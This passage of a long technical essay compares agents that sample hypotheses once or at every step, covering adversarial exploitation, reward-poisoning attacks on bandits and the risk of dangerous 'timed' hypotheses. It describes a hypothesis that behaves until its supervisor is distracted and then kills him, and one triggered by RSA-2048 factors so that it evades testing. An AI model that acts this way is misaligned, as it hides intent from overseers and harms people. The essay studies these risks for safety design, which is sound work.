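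Their remedy is to subtract a random amount from each option's past losses before comparing them. The agent can draw these amounts once at the start or again in every round. If the opponent fixes all the losses in advance, both methods have the same average loss. If the opponent can see the agent's past decisions, it may work out the single draw and use it to force a large loss. Hutter and Poland prove that with fresh draws, the limits on average loss hold even against this opponent, because it can't learn anything about the next draw from past decisions. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) uses the same step from a single draw to independent draws. The proof assumes the agent sees what every option would have lost, so it doesn't cover an agent that sees only the result of its own choice.

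Sampling at every step also makes the total loss more predictable when the losses are fixed in advance. If the average total is 300, Hutter and Poland's bounds give at least a 90% chance that the actual total will be within 52 of it. With a single draw, their bound guarantees only that the chance of losing 600 or more is at most one half.

#### Odds that fit the game

Even odds are right for matching pennies because both sides of the coin are worth the same. Suppose instead that a guard can protect one of two buildings, and a thief who knows the guard's odds can take 3 from the first or 1 from the second if the building is unguarded. If the guard protects the first building with probability q, the thief can expect 3(1 − q) from the first and q from the second. The guard does best by making these equal at q = 3/4, for an average loss of 0.75. Even odds would lose 1.5 on average. A guard who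 is 90% sure that thieves prefer the second building, and chooses which building to protect by sampling from that belief, leaves the first unguarded nine times in ten and loses 2.7 on average.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used odds computed in this way. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the program they use. In August 2007 it began choosing which inbound roads get vehicle checkpoints, and that November it began choosing which terminals dog patrols visit. Previously, the police alternated their checkpoints, closing the ones they had opened the day before, and an attacker could learn this pattern by watching.

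The program treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a set of odds and a follower, who may know them, picks the best reply. The *Stackelberg value* is the highest payoff the leader can expect. For example, if there are three roads and two checkpoints, and the third road matters little, the program might choose the first two roads with probability 0.7 and each of the other two pairs with probability 0.15. It then draws each schedule at random with those probabilities. Officers can override a schedule, but the program warns them when they force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one, since frequent overrides would change the odds.

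The police don't know what kind of attacker they face. A posterior sampler would draw one kind and plan for it. ARMOR instead computes a single set of odds that weighs every kind by its probability. In a test with two kinds of attacker, those odds hardly changed as the probability of one kind went from 0.1 to 0.9, so the payoffs mattered far more than the beliefs about which kind the police faced.

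The evidence that the schedules work comes mainly from the model. On a typical Friday, three dog units at ARMOR's odds scored 1.37 and six units at equal odds scored −1.47. ARMOR's odds are the best possible under the payoffs used in the calculation, so the comparison measures how much the weighting matters if those payoffs are right. Police also made several arrests at the scheduled checkpoints, but Pita and colleagues note that this was not a controlled experiment.

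A defender that learns from past attacks still needs to randomise. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives an example in which a defender always picks the best defence against the attacks recorded so far. The defender chooses wrongly twice in every six rounds, and its regret over 600 rounds is at least 58.

#### When the agent doesn't know the payoffs

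An agent that is unsure of the payoffs can sample a complete payoff table from its posterior and choose its actions with the probabilities that are best for that table. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, show how an informed opponent can exploit this strategy.

In their example, the agent goes left or right while the opponent goes up or down. The agent scores r if it goes left and the opponent goes up, where r is equally likely to be 1 or −1. It scores −1 if it goes right and the opponent goes down, and 0 otherwise. The agent should always go left if r is 1, and choose left or right with equal probability if r is −1.

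Suppose r is 1, and the opponent knows this and always goes down. The every-step agent draws the wrong table in half the rounds and goes right in half of those, so a quarter of all rounds end in a loss of 1. It can see r only if the opponent goes up, so its posterior stays at one half and it keeps losing an average of 25 per 100 rounds. A draw-once agent would also lose an average of 25 over 100 rounds, but with an even chance of losing either nothing or about 50.

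An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule provably avoids this trap. It assigns each uncertain payoff the highest value that the data reasonably allow, so here the agent goes left. If r were −1, the opponent could profit only by going up, which would reveal r. Against any opponent, the rule's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

Sampling does much better when nobody is hiding information from the learner. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) studies a single learner that controls both players. In each round, the learner draws one payoff table and plays an equilibrium of it, a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain by switching alone. The *gap* is the total the two players could gain by switching to their best replies in the true game. If the true game has only one equilibrium, the gap summed over T rounds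 grows no faster than √T, or log T if that equilibrium involves no randomising. For matching pennies with payoff noise of standard deviation 1, the paper's formula gives a total of about 450 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.045 per round.

### Opponents who supply the evidence

Suppose the courier's bridge is good, but she learns how each crossing went only from a log. A rival changes half of the "clear" entries for the bridge to "slow". After 30 crossings, about 24 were clear, but the log shows 12 clear and 18 slow. Each clear entry multiplies the odds on "good bridge" by 4 and each slow one divides them by 4, so if she started from even odds, the odds are now 4,096 to 1 against it. She will sample "good bridge" about once in 4,000 mornings and take the tunnel on the rest, so the rival will rarely need to change another entry.

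Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, proved that attacks of this kind can succeed with very little total change to the rewards. Their attacker picks a target action that isn't the best one. It sees each action and reward, and can lower the reward by any amount before the agent receives it. It doesn't know the true average rewards, but knows how noisy the rewards are. The theorems cover a UCB rule and an "ε-greedy" rule, which takes the action with the best record except for occasional random choices that become rarer over time. In both cases, the agent takes the target action in all but about log T of T rounds, and the total amount by which the attacker alters rewards also grows only with log T. This total grows slowly because the attacker alters rewards only when the agent takes another action, which soon becomes rare.

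In a simulation with two actions, the ε-greedy agent chose the worse action in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds when attacked and in 6 when not. The UCB agent chose it in all but 2 of 10 million rounds when attacked and in 156 when not. The optimism that protected UCB when an opponent withheld information didn't protect it when the opponent falsified information. The theorems don't apply directly where rewards have fixed limits, as in the courier's log. Jun and colleagues left posterior sampling to future work.

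Choosing an algorithm designed for rewards set by an opponent doesn't solve the problem. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can steer any *no-regret* bandit algorithm to a target action in nearly every round, while the average change to the rewards per round shrinks to zero. A no-regret algorithm eventually does as well per round as the best single action in hindsight, but this guarantee applies to the rewards the agent receives, which the attacker has altered.

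A posterior-sampling agent that sees only altered rewards can't compute the true posterior. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Wang and Singh, 2024) replaces it with a "pseudo-posterior" that is harder to manipulate. The paper proves near-optimal regret under any attack strategy, whether or not the agent knows the attacker's budget. The results cover bandit problems, including some where rewards depend linearly on known features, but not multi-step planning.

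#### What a draw-once agent gains by ignoring evidence

An agent that samples its model once is unaffected by anything added to the log afterward. Whether this helps depends on how likely the evidence is to be false. At one extreme, the courier has an honest log, which eventually leads her to the right route. At the other, a rival controls the log completely and it leads her to the wrong one. Under either hypothesis, the wrong route gives her 30 fewer clear crossings per 100 than the right one.

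If her prior probabilities are p and 1 − p, a single draw is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). The table gives the long-run average loss per 100 mornings.

| Courier | Honest log | Log under a rival's control |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps updating | 0 | 30 |
| Draws once, prior 0.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Draws once, prior 0.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Ignoring the log is better if the chance that a rival controls it is above 2p(1 − p). This threshold is 50% with an even prior and 18% with a prior of 0.9, so an agent that already knows a lot has less to lose by ignoring the log. An agent that waits for evidence before it samples a hypothesis, as suggested earlier for agents that must stick to one, can be attacked while it waits.

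#### Steering an agent without false evidence

An opponent can mislead a learner by how it plays. Much of the work on this concerns *mean-based* learners, which almost always take the action that would have earned the most so far. Several standard no-regret methods are mean-based, including versions of Hutter and Poland's perturbed rule.

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, consider a seller who auctions an item each round to one buyer, whose valuation varies. If the buyer is mean-based, the seller can collect nearly all the value the buyer places on the items. The seller gives the item away in early rounds so that certain bids build up a good record, then overcharges for those bids later. The buyer keeps making them because their record is still the best. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, extend the result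 to several mean-based buyers with valuations drawn from the same distribution. Both results depend on buyers being willing to bid more than the item is worth to them.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study games in general. They assume the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

| Conditions | What the opponent can earn per round in the long run |
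|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner | At least the Stackelberg value, to within any small margin |
| A no-regret learner in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss | No more than the Stackelberg value |
| A no-regret learner with only two actions | No more than the Stackelberg value |
| A learner with no swap regret | No more than the Stackelberg value |
| A mean-based learner with three or more actions | More than the Stackelberg value in some games |

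*Swap regret* is how much the learner could have gained by replacing one action with another in every round where it used the first. The last row is based on an example, shown here with one small payoff set to 0.1. Each cell lists the learner's payoff, then the opponent's.

| Learner's action | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 2 | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| 3 | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

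The Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent achieves it by playing X and Y equally often, with the learner replying with action 3.

Now suppose the opponent plays X for 500 rounds and then Y for 500. After the first 500, action 1 would have earned the learner 50, action 2 would have lost it 500, and action 3 would have earned 0. After the switch, action 1 loses its lead within 50 rounds. Action 2 gains 1 per round but needs all 500 to recover, so action 3 has the best record for the last 450 rounds and the learner plays it. The opponent earns 2 in each of those rounds, 900 in total. The learner has no ordinary regret, because it ends at 0 and no single action played throughout would have done better. Its swap regret is 450, because action 2 would have earned 1 in every round in which it played action 3.

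The same plan can work against an every-step agent. Suppose each of its hypotheses gives the opponent a fixed chance of playing Y, with all chances equally likely at first. Action 3 is the best reply to any chance between 1/11 and 1/2. The share of Y so far reaches 1/11 at round 550 and 1/2 only at round 1,000, so between those rounds nearly all the agent's draws lead it to play action 3. The agent's model is misspecified because none of its hypotheses describes an opponent who switches to Y halfway. The opponent can't steer a draw-once agent this way, but if the agent draws a hypothesis for which action 3 is the best reply, an opponent who notices can play Y and earn 2 in every remaining round.

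These attacks require planning. Deng and colleagues express the best plan against a mean-based learner as a control problem but leave it unsolved. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that their formulation gives no efficient general method for finding the plan, although the Stackelberg value of a single round is quick to compute. Against several learners, the opponent can't always earn even that value, as *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows with a two-learner example.

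### Opponents who can make the agent draw again

Suppose each draw has a 5% chance of producing an outcome that the opponent wants. If the opponent can make the agent draw 20 times independently, the probability that the outcome occurs at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent instead stores its first draw and returns it at every request, the probability stays at 5% however many requests the opponent makes.

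The expected number of occurrences is 20 × 0.05 = 1, whether the agent stores one draw or redraws at every step. With a stored draw, there is a 5% chance that the outcome occurs all 20 times and a 95% chance that it never does. Storing the draw therefore helps if the opponent needs only one occurrence, but it doesn't change the average harm if harm adds up across occurrences.

If an outcome has probability p per draw, k draws produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.05, this probability passes 50% at the 14th draw and 95% at the 59th. Reducing p to 0.01 only delays the 50% point to the 69th draw. An agent that must keep this probability below 10% at p = 0.05 can allow at most two draws.

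The calculation counts every draw the opponent can reach. If 20 copies of an agent each store their own draw, the opponent has the same 64% chance as against one agent that draws 20 times. The chance is also the same if one agent loses its record at each restart and ends up drawing 20 times.

If the agent redraws its model when surprised, an opponent can also force redraws by showing it irrelevant observations. Under the original form of that rule, 24 rolls of a fair die cause at least 20 redraws on average, without changing the agent's posterior. Dividing each likelihood by the largest one, as described earlier, prevents these redraws.

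If the agent stored a single move for matching pennies, an opponent who watched it play could exploit it. The agent can instead store 100 fair coin tosses at deployment and use one per round, like the list of letters described earlier. Seeing the first seven tosses doesn't help the opponent predict the eighth, and a second request for the seventh returns the same answer. The list must stay secret, and each round must count only once, because an opponent who could replay round seven would already know the agent's move.

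## Estimating the risk that a dangerous hypothesis gets to act

An agent that samples hypotheses can cause a disaster even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Acting on one of its hypotheses might cause serious harm, and the agent may draw this *dangerous hypothesis* as long as it has any posterior weight. Suppose the weight is 0.01 and nothing the agent observes changes it.

### Disasters that take one action or several

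If a single action is enough to cause the disaster, an agent that samples once has a 1% risk, however long it works. An agent that samples at every step avoids the disaster for T steps with probability 0.99ᵀ, so its risk is 63% over 100 steps and more than 99.9% over 1,000.

Now suppose the disaster takes three actions in a row, and any other action in between undoes the progress, as with a floodgate that swings shut whenever the agent stops cranking. The draw-once agent's risk is still 1%, because it carries out whatever its hypothesis recommends. The every-step agent causes the disaster only if it draws the dangerous hypothesis three times in a row. The probability of this starting at any given step is 0.01³, or one in a million. There are 998 possible starting points in 1,000 steps, so its risk is about 0.1%.

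In general, if the dangerous hypothesis has weight w and the disaster takes k consecutive actions, the every-step agent's risk over T steps is roughly T × wᵏ, as long as that number is small. The draw-once agent's risk is w. The two are equal when

T = w^−(k − 1),

which is 0.01^−(k − 1) here. The every-step agent is safer in shorter deployments and the draw-once agent in longer ones.

| Consecutive actions needed | Every-step risk over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Crossover with draw-once risk of 1% |
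|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% | practically 100% | 1 step |
| 2 | 1% | 9.4% | 63% | 100 steps |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10,000 steps |

Holding periods between these extremes can be much worse than either. The next table covers a disaster that requires three consecutive actions, in a deployment of 1,000 steps.

| Holding period | Risk |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.1% |
| 2 steps | 4.8% |
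| 3 steps | 96.5% |
| 10 steps | 63% |
| 100 steps | 9.6% |
| 1,000 steps | 1% |

An agent that holds each draw for three steps has just enough time to finish the harmful plan, and it makes 333 such draws. Persistence let an agent reach the end of the ten-step chain, but an agent that holds a draw long enough to finish a useful ten-step experiment can also finish a harmful plan of the same length.

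The figures rest on several assumptions:

- the dangerous hypothesis keeps its weight of 0.01;
- each draw is independent of the others;
- the hypothesis recommends the harmful actions at every step;
- the harm is permanent;
- no other hypothesis contributes to it, and any other action resets it.

This result depends heavily on the last assumption. If the three harmful actions can come at any time, as when an agent loosens three bolts that nobody checks, redrawing no longer interrupts the plan. The every-step agent draws the dangerous hypothesis about ten times in 1,000 steps, and has a 99.7% chance of drawing it at least three times.

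An every-step agent can cause a disaster even when none of its hypotheses is dangerous. Suppose hypothesis A recommends opening the left valve of a tank and hypothesis B recommends opening the right one, each with probability 0.5. Either valve alone is safe, but the tank floods if both are open. A draw-once agent opens only one valve, so it never floods the tank. An every-step agent that draws and acts ten times opens both with probability 99.8%. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post on learning safely from a human demonstrator, raised this problem for safety arguments that check one action at a time.

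### Evidence that removes the hypothesis

Suppose the dangerous hypothesis has a weight of about 0.01 at the first step and each observation halves its odds. Its weight is then about 0.005 at the second step and 0.0025 at the third. Over all steps, the weights add up to about 0.02, so if one action is enough for disaster, the risk from an agent that samples at every step never exceeds about 2%, however long it runs. If each observation reduces the odds by only a tenth, the limit is just under 10%.

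The draw-once agent's risk stays at 1% unless it delays its draw. If it can act safely for ten steps before drawing, the dangerous hypothesis's weight and the agent's risk both fall by a factor of about 1,000.

The evidence has to reduce the hypothesis's weight quickly enough to limit the every-step agent's total risk. If the weight at step t is 0.01/t, it tends to zero, but the sum of the weights grows without limit. The agent's risk is then about 7% over 1,000 steps and 13% over a million, and it approaches 100% as the number of steps grows.

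Like the courier's "bad bridge", a hypothesis that is wrong only about what happens when the floodgate opens keeps its weight until somebody opens the gate.

### Harm that can be undone

If each harmful action does a fixed amount of repairable damage, the important quantity is the number of harmful actions. As before, the average is 10 over 1,000 steps under either schedule. The every-step agent will usually take between 4 and 16 harmful actions, so a repair crew that can handle 20 incidents would nearly always cope. The draw-once agent takes no harmful actions with probability 0.99 and 1,000 with probability 0.01, and 1,000 incidents would overwhelm the same crew.

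The comparison changes if the operator notices the first harmful action and permanently removes the hypothesis. The every-step agent then almost certainly takes one harmful action, while the draw-once agent takes one with probability 0.01. Both would average 10 without close supervision, so supervision helps more when an agent rarely resamples. It works only if the first harmful action is survivable and the operator can see it.

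### Hypotheses that are right until a chosen moment

No evidence counts against some false hypotheses until it is too late. Suppose a hypothesis makes the same predictions as the truth until step 500, and then wrongly predicts that a harmful action will be beneficial. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both hypotheses by the same likelihoods for the first 499 steps, so the odds between them don't change.

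The weight of this *timed hypothesis* can rise as the agent learns. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.09, the timed hypothesis has 0.01, and other false hypotheses share the remaining 0.90. Once the evidence eliminates the others, the true hypothesis has a posterior of 0.9 and the timed hypothesis has 0.1. A draw-once agent that waited for this evidence before drawing would raise its risk of drawing the timed hypothesis from 1% to 10%. Waiting would also make the agent better at its task, so good performance is weak evidence of safety here.

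The effect of redrawing depends on how long the opportunity for harm lasts. Suppose the dangerous hypothesis has a weight of 0.01. If the harmful action is possible only at step 500, both agents have a 1% risk, because only the hypothesis they are using at that step matters. If acting on the hypothesis would mean taking the harmful action at each of 100 steps, and nothing refutes the hypothesis during that time, the every-step agent's risk is 63%. If the disaster requires three consecutive actions starting at step 500, the every-step agent's risk is one in a million.

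#### How much weight such a hypothesis could have

Michael Cohen, who wrote the post, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about this in the discussion. They had in mind an ideal learner whose hypotheses are computer programs and whose prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length. A timed hypothesis seven bits longer than the true program would therefore have about 0.8% of the true program's prior probability. If it were ten bits shorter than the true program, it would be 1,024 times as probable under the prior.

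Cohen expected the truth to be shorter than a timed program. A timed program has to compute the truth to predict correctly, and it also needs instructions for when and how to depart from it, so deleting those instructions should leave a shorter program. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always shorter than the whole. A short program can work out a longer one and then run it, so the part that predicts correctly may be long when written out separately. He added that if the programs are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising for the dangerous one to be 100 bits shorter. That difference would multiply its relative weight by 2¹⁰⁰.

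Neither of them had a proof, and their estimates of the risk differ vastly. The 0.01 in the calculations above is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real system.

#### Many hypotheses with the same moment

One participant in the discussion explained why many timed hypotheses might lead to action at the same moment. In the participant's example, each hypothesis contains a planner with a different goal, and the human supervisor will smash the machine with a hammer if it misbehaves. Every planner would do best to behave as expected until the supervisor is distracted and then kill him, and their plans would differ only after that.

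In such a case the weights add. If there are 20 of these hypotheses with a weight of 0.01 each, the harmful action has a probability of 0.2 at that moment under either schedule. Redrawing also gives less protection against longer plans, because switching from one of these hypotheses to another doesn't interrupt a plan they share. For a plan of three consecutive actions, the every-step agent's risk is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If each hypothesis led to a different plan, the risk would be 20 in a million.

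#### Why testing may miss them

If a hypothesis misbehaves at a random time, testing can reveal it. Another participant estimated that running a system through n simulated deployments, each as long as the real one, can reduce the chance of failure to the order of 1/n. A designer who wants a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 1,000 times as much testing as deployment, which is difficult but possible.

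Testing doesn't work if the misbehaviour depends on a condition that testers can't imitate. For example, a hypothesis might depart from the truth only after the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored, appear in its input. A program can easily check proposed factors by multiplying them, but testers can't supply the right ones, so the hypothesis will pass every test they can run.

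The participants disagreed about whether this matters in practice. A designer could train the system on artificial worlds from the same distribution as the real one, so nothing would distinguish testing from deployment. Critics doubted that a competitive system could learn without real-world data, which would include clues such as the date.

### Many copies of one agent

An operator who runs 1,000 copies of a draw-once agent has to decide whether each copy makes its own draw or all of them share one. With separate draws, an average of 10 copies hold the dangerous hypothesis, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.9%. With a shared draw, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 hold it and a 99% chance that none does.

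The better choice depends on how many copies it takes to cause the disaster.

| Dangerous copies needed | Risk with separate draws | Risk with a shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 10 | 54% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 100 | less than 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 1% |

Separate draws are worse for harm that one copy can do alone, such as releasing a pathogen or publishing a secret, while a shared draw is worse for harm that the other copies could prevent or absorb. If 1,000 copies each control a small power station, the grid can survive the loss of 10 stations but not of all of them. A shared draw is also worse if some copies check the work of others, because a checker that holds the same dangerous hypothesis will approve the harmful action. Here the crossover lies between 18 and 19 copies. If the damage from each copy adds up, the average total is the same either way.

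Separate draws also make a dangerous hypothesis easier to detect. If 10 of 1,000 copies draw it, they will stand out from the other 990, unless the hypothesis leads them to act normally until later. If all the copies share one draw, they act on the same hypothesis, so comparing them can't expose it.

Running many copies of an agent also weakens the protection that resampling at every step gives against longer plans. If a disaster takes three consecutive actions by one copy, a single agent that resamples at every step has a 0.1% risk of causing it over 1,000 steps. With 1,000 such agents sampling independently, the chance that at least one causes it is 63%.

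### Whether a trained neural network is a draw

The calculations so far assume an agent that keeps a list of hypotheses and picks from it. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which have no such list. Training by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) starts with random values for the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, and adjusts them in small steps to reduce its errors on batches of training data. Many settings of the parameters usually fit the data equally well, but training ends at only one, and the developer uses that setting in every copy. In this respect a trained network resembles a draw-once agent whose copies share a draw.

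In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano suggested that searching for a neural network is like searching for the most probable hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Cohen similarly described a network in use as running a hypothesis already selected.

The risk depends on whether a learner picks the most probable hypothesis or draws one at random according to the weights. If a dangerous hypothesis has weight 0.01 and a safe one has 0.99, a random draw selects the dangerous one 1% of the time, and picking the most probable never does. But if the safe weight is spread over 198 hypotheses with 0.005 each, a learner that picks the most probable hypothesis will always choose the dangerous one.

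#### Evidence that training resembles sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested how closely training matches a random draw from a posterior. In their posterior, the probability of a function is the chance that a network with random parameters computes it, given that the network fits all the training data. They defined a function by the labels the network gives to a small set of test images.

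In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times, from different starting points, to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They used 10,000 images for training and 100 others for testing. They also took a million samples from an approximation to the posterior that is exact for infinitely wide networks. About 10³⁰ labellings of the test images were possible, but 913 that both methods found accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. For the common labellings, the probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten.

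This is good evidence that training favours much the same functions as the posterior in simple tasks, but much weaker evidence about a dangerous hypothesis with a weight of 0.01. An error of up to a factor of ten either way would put the risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The remaining 2.3% of training runs produced functions that didn't appear once in a million posterior samples, so the match is worst for rare functions. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the functions that both methods found still covered 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the training runs.

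The experiment also can't detect timed hypotheses because of how a function is defined. Two networks that label the 100 test images identically count as the same function, even if one behaves quite differently on an image outside the set.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports further agreement between training and the posterior for extremely wide networks. In one comparison, only the final layer of a network 16,384 units wide was trained. The theoretical correspondence becomes exact in that setting, which is far from how developers train large systems.

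#### Tests that separate the network from its training

If training only sampled from the posterior, random parameters that happen to fit the data should perform as well on new data as trained ones. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compared 2,000 networks of each kind, all of which correctly labelled the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. On new images, the randomly sampled networks averaged 82.8% accuracy and the trained ones 96.3%. An earlier study had found hardly any difference, but it started training from unsuitable parameter values, which made SGD stop improving too soon. When Peleg and Hein used those values, their trained networks also reached only 83.6%.

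Theory supports them in at least one setting. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network that reconstructs a table of numbers from partial measurements. They proved that as the network gets wider, random parameters that fit the data eventually do no better on new measurements than parameters drawn without looking at the data. Gradient descent still does well in wide networks. As the network gets deeper, random parameters that fit the data improve until they are nearly perfect.

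The advantage of gradient training over random solutions also seems to depend on the amount of training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that experiments with up to 32 training examples had favoured SGD, while experiments with far more data had found random solutions about as good. They tested networks with 30, 300 and 600 training images, using a method from physics to estimate how many parameter settings give each level of accuracy. The advantage generally shrank as the data grew. Their networks had at most about 152,000 parameters, each limited to two values, so applying the trend to a large language model is a long extrapolation.

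Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training real networks probably doesn't sample from the posterior. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up in a given region of good solutions is proportional to the region's size under the starting distribution, even though SGD doesn't sample correctly within it. This weaker claim would be enough for the comparison with a random draw if safe and dangerous behaviour belonged to different regions, but it can't be used to estimate the risk if both occur in the same region.

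Papers on long training runs also disagree about what happens near a solution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a fixed step size eventually bounces around an optimum, and that with suitable settings its positions approximate samples from the posterior. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) solves a case in which SGD ends up on a single line through parameter space, while the posterior spreads probability over the whole space, so the standard measure of the difference between the two distributions is infinite. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) take a middle position in *Almost Bayesian*. They find that SGD settles locally into a *tempered* posterior, which has sharper or flatter peaks than the original, adjusted for which regions SGD can reach.

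A designer therefore can't treat a dangerous hypothesis's posterior weight as the probability that training will produce it. The true probability could be higher or lower, and experiments that measure average accuracy reveal little about rare functions. Retraining the network doesn't guarantee an independent draw. One participant in the 2021 discussion pointed to evidence that networks from the same training process behave similarly, so 1,000 separately trained networks may fail together almost as if they were a single draw.

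Fixed parameters also don't guarantee that a network keeps acting on one hypothesis about its current task. Cohen suggested that a network could learn to consider several models of the world each time it computes an output, and compare them before acting. Training would then fix how it weighs hypotheses, but the hypothesis it acts on could still change from one input to the next. The language models that couldn't keep a secret word in hangman also had fixed parameters.

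## Rules that act without drawing a hypothesis

An agent can use all of its hypotheses to choose an action instead of drawing one of them. It can average their predictions, count their votes, or act only where they agree and otherwise ask a person. These rules can reduce the influence of a dangerous hypothesis, but they tend to make the agent learn more slowly or depend on help.

### Averaging and voting

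The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant compares three rules for an agent that wants the highest reward in the next round:

- *Averaging* takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole posterior.
- *Voting* gives each hypothesis's posterior weight to the action that is best under it, and takes the action with the most weight.
- *Sampling* takes each action with a probability equal to the weight behind it, as the every-step agent does.

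Voting keeps the agent from choosing an action because of a large reward that only an unlikely hypothesis predicts. Suppose an action earns a million points under a hypothesis with weight 0.001 and nothing otherwise. Its average is 1,000 points, so an averaging agent prefers it to a certain 10 points. In a vote, the action gets only 0.1% of the weight and loses.

The drawback is that the result depends on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. Suppose a suitcase has a six-digit lock, and the agent earns 10 points for a correct guess, 1 for a wrong guess and 9 for passing. If each of the million combinations is a separate hypothesis, every vote goes to some guess and none to passing. If a single hypothesis treats the combination as random, a guess is worth barely more than 1 point on average, so passing gets the vote. Sampling has the same weakness, but averaging gives the same answer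 either way.

Garrabrant shows that sampling differs from voting in one respect. Take the probability that the agent does what is best under each hypothesis. Voting maximises the ordinary weighted average of these probabilities, while sampling maximises their weighted geometric average. If two hypotheses with weights 0.7 and 0.3 favour different actions, and the agent takes the first action with probability q, the geometric average is

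q^0.7 × (1 − q)^0.3,

which is highest at q = 0.7. It is zero if either action has no chance at all, so sampling always leaves some room for the less likely hypothesis.

### A warning about wolves

Garrabrant argues for sampling with an example in which one hypothesis is almost true but wrongly predicts that wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain action. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 points a day by taking a road and 1 by taking a forest path. Under the wolves hypothesis, it earns nothing from the day it first takes the path onward.

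| Rule | Wolves hypothesis has weight 0.3 | Wolves hypothesis has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Never takes the path | Never takes the path |
| Voting | Takes the path on day 1 | Never takes the path |
| Sampling every day | First takes it on day 1.4 on average | First takes it on day 2.5 on average |

If there are no wolves, one trip along the path proves it, but an agent that always stays on the road never finds out and loses 0.2 points a day forever.

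The usual remedy is occasional random trials. If their rate stays constant, the agent goes on making needless mistakes, but if they become rarer, it may never test the warning. Suppose the wolves hypothesis applies only on days whose number is a power of two, and an averaging agent tries the path on day t with probability 1/t. Counting from day 2, there is a 29% chance that it doesn't try the path on any of those days. A sampling agent's chance of testing the warning stays the same from one such day to the next until it does so.

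Garrabrant leaves aside the case in which the warning is true. In that case, with a weight of 0.6 on wolves, an agent that samples every day has a 92% chance of being eaten within five days. An agent that draws once has a 40% chance, and the averaging and voting agents are safe. With a weight of 0.3, the voting agent goes into the forest on the first morning.

The averaging agent is right to refuse the path here, even over a long life. Trying the path earns an average of 1 − w points per day, where w is the weight on wolves, because the agent either keeps the path's full reward or loses everything. The road earns 0.8, so trying the path is worthwhile only if w is below 0.2, however many days remain. If the wolves took only one day's reward, trying the path would be worthwhile even at w = 0.6, provided more than six days remained. Sampling therefore has the advantage when mistakes are reversible.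 Leike and colleagues also had to assume this to show that sampling's regret per step tends to zero.

### Acting only where the models agree

An agent can avoid testing warnings itself if it can ask someone who knows the area. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed such a rule for an agent that learns to imitate a human demonstrator in a world that never resets. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, each giving a probability for every action after every history. At each step, the agent does the following:

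1. It updates its posterior on the actions the demonstrator has chosen, ignoring the ones it chose itself.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the leading ones. A model counts as leading if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it.
4. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

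Suppose four models have weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and α is 0.1. The agent drops the fourth because its share of the total weight is less than α. The other three give action a the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and action b the probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The agent takes a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.5, and asks with probability 0.4.

If the true model is among the leading ones, the agent never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Queries add to the action's total probability, because the demonstrator may pick the same action when asked. If the agent asks with probability q, the total is at most (1 + q) times the demonstrator's probability. In the example, if the first model is true, b happens with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is 1.4 times the demonstrator's 0.5. An action the demonstrator would never take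 has probability zero, whatever weight a dangerous model has. With the two valves that are safe only separately, the agent would find no agreement and would ask.

#### What the theorems guarantee

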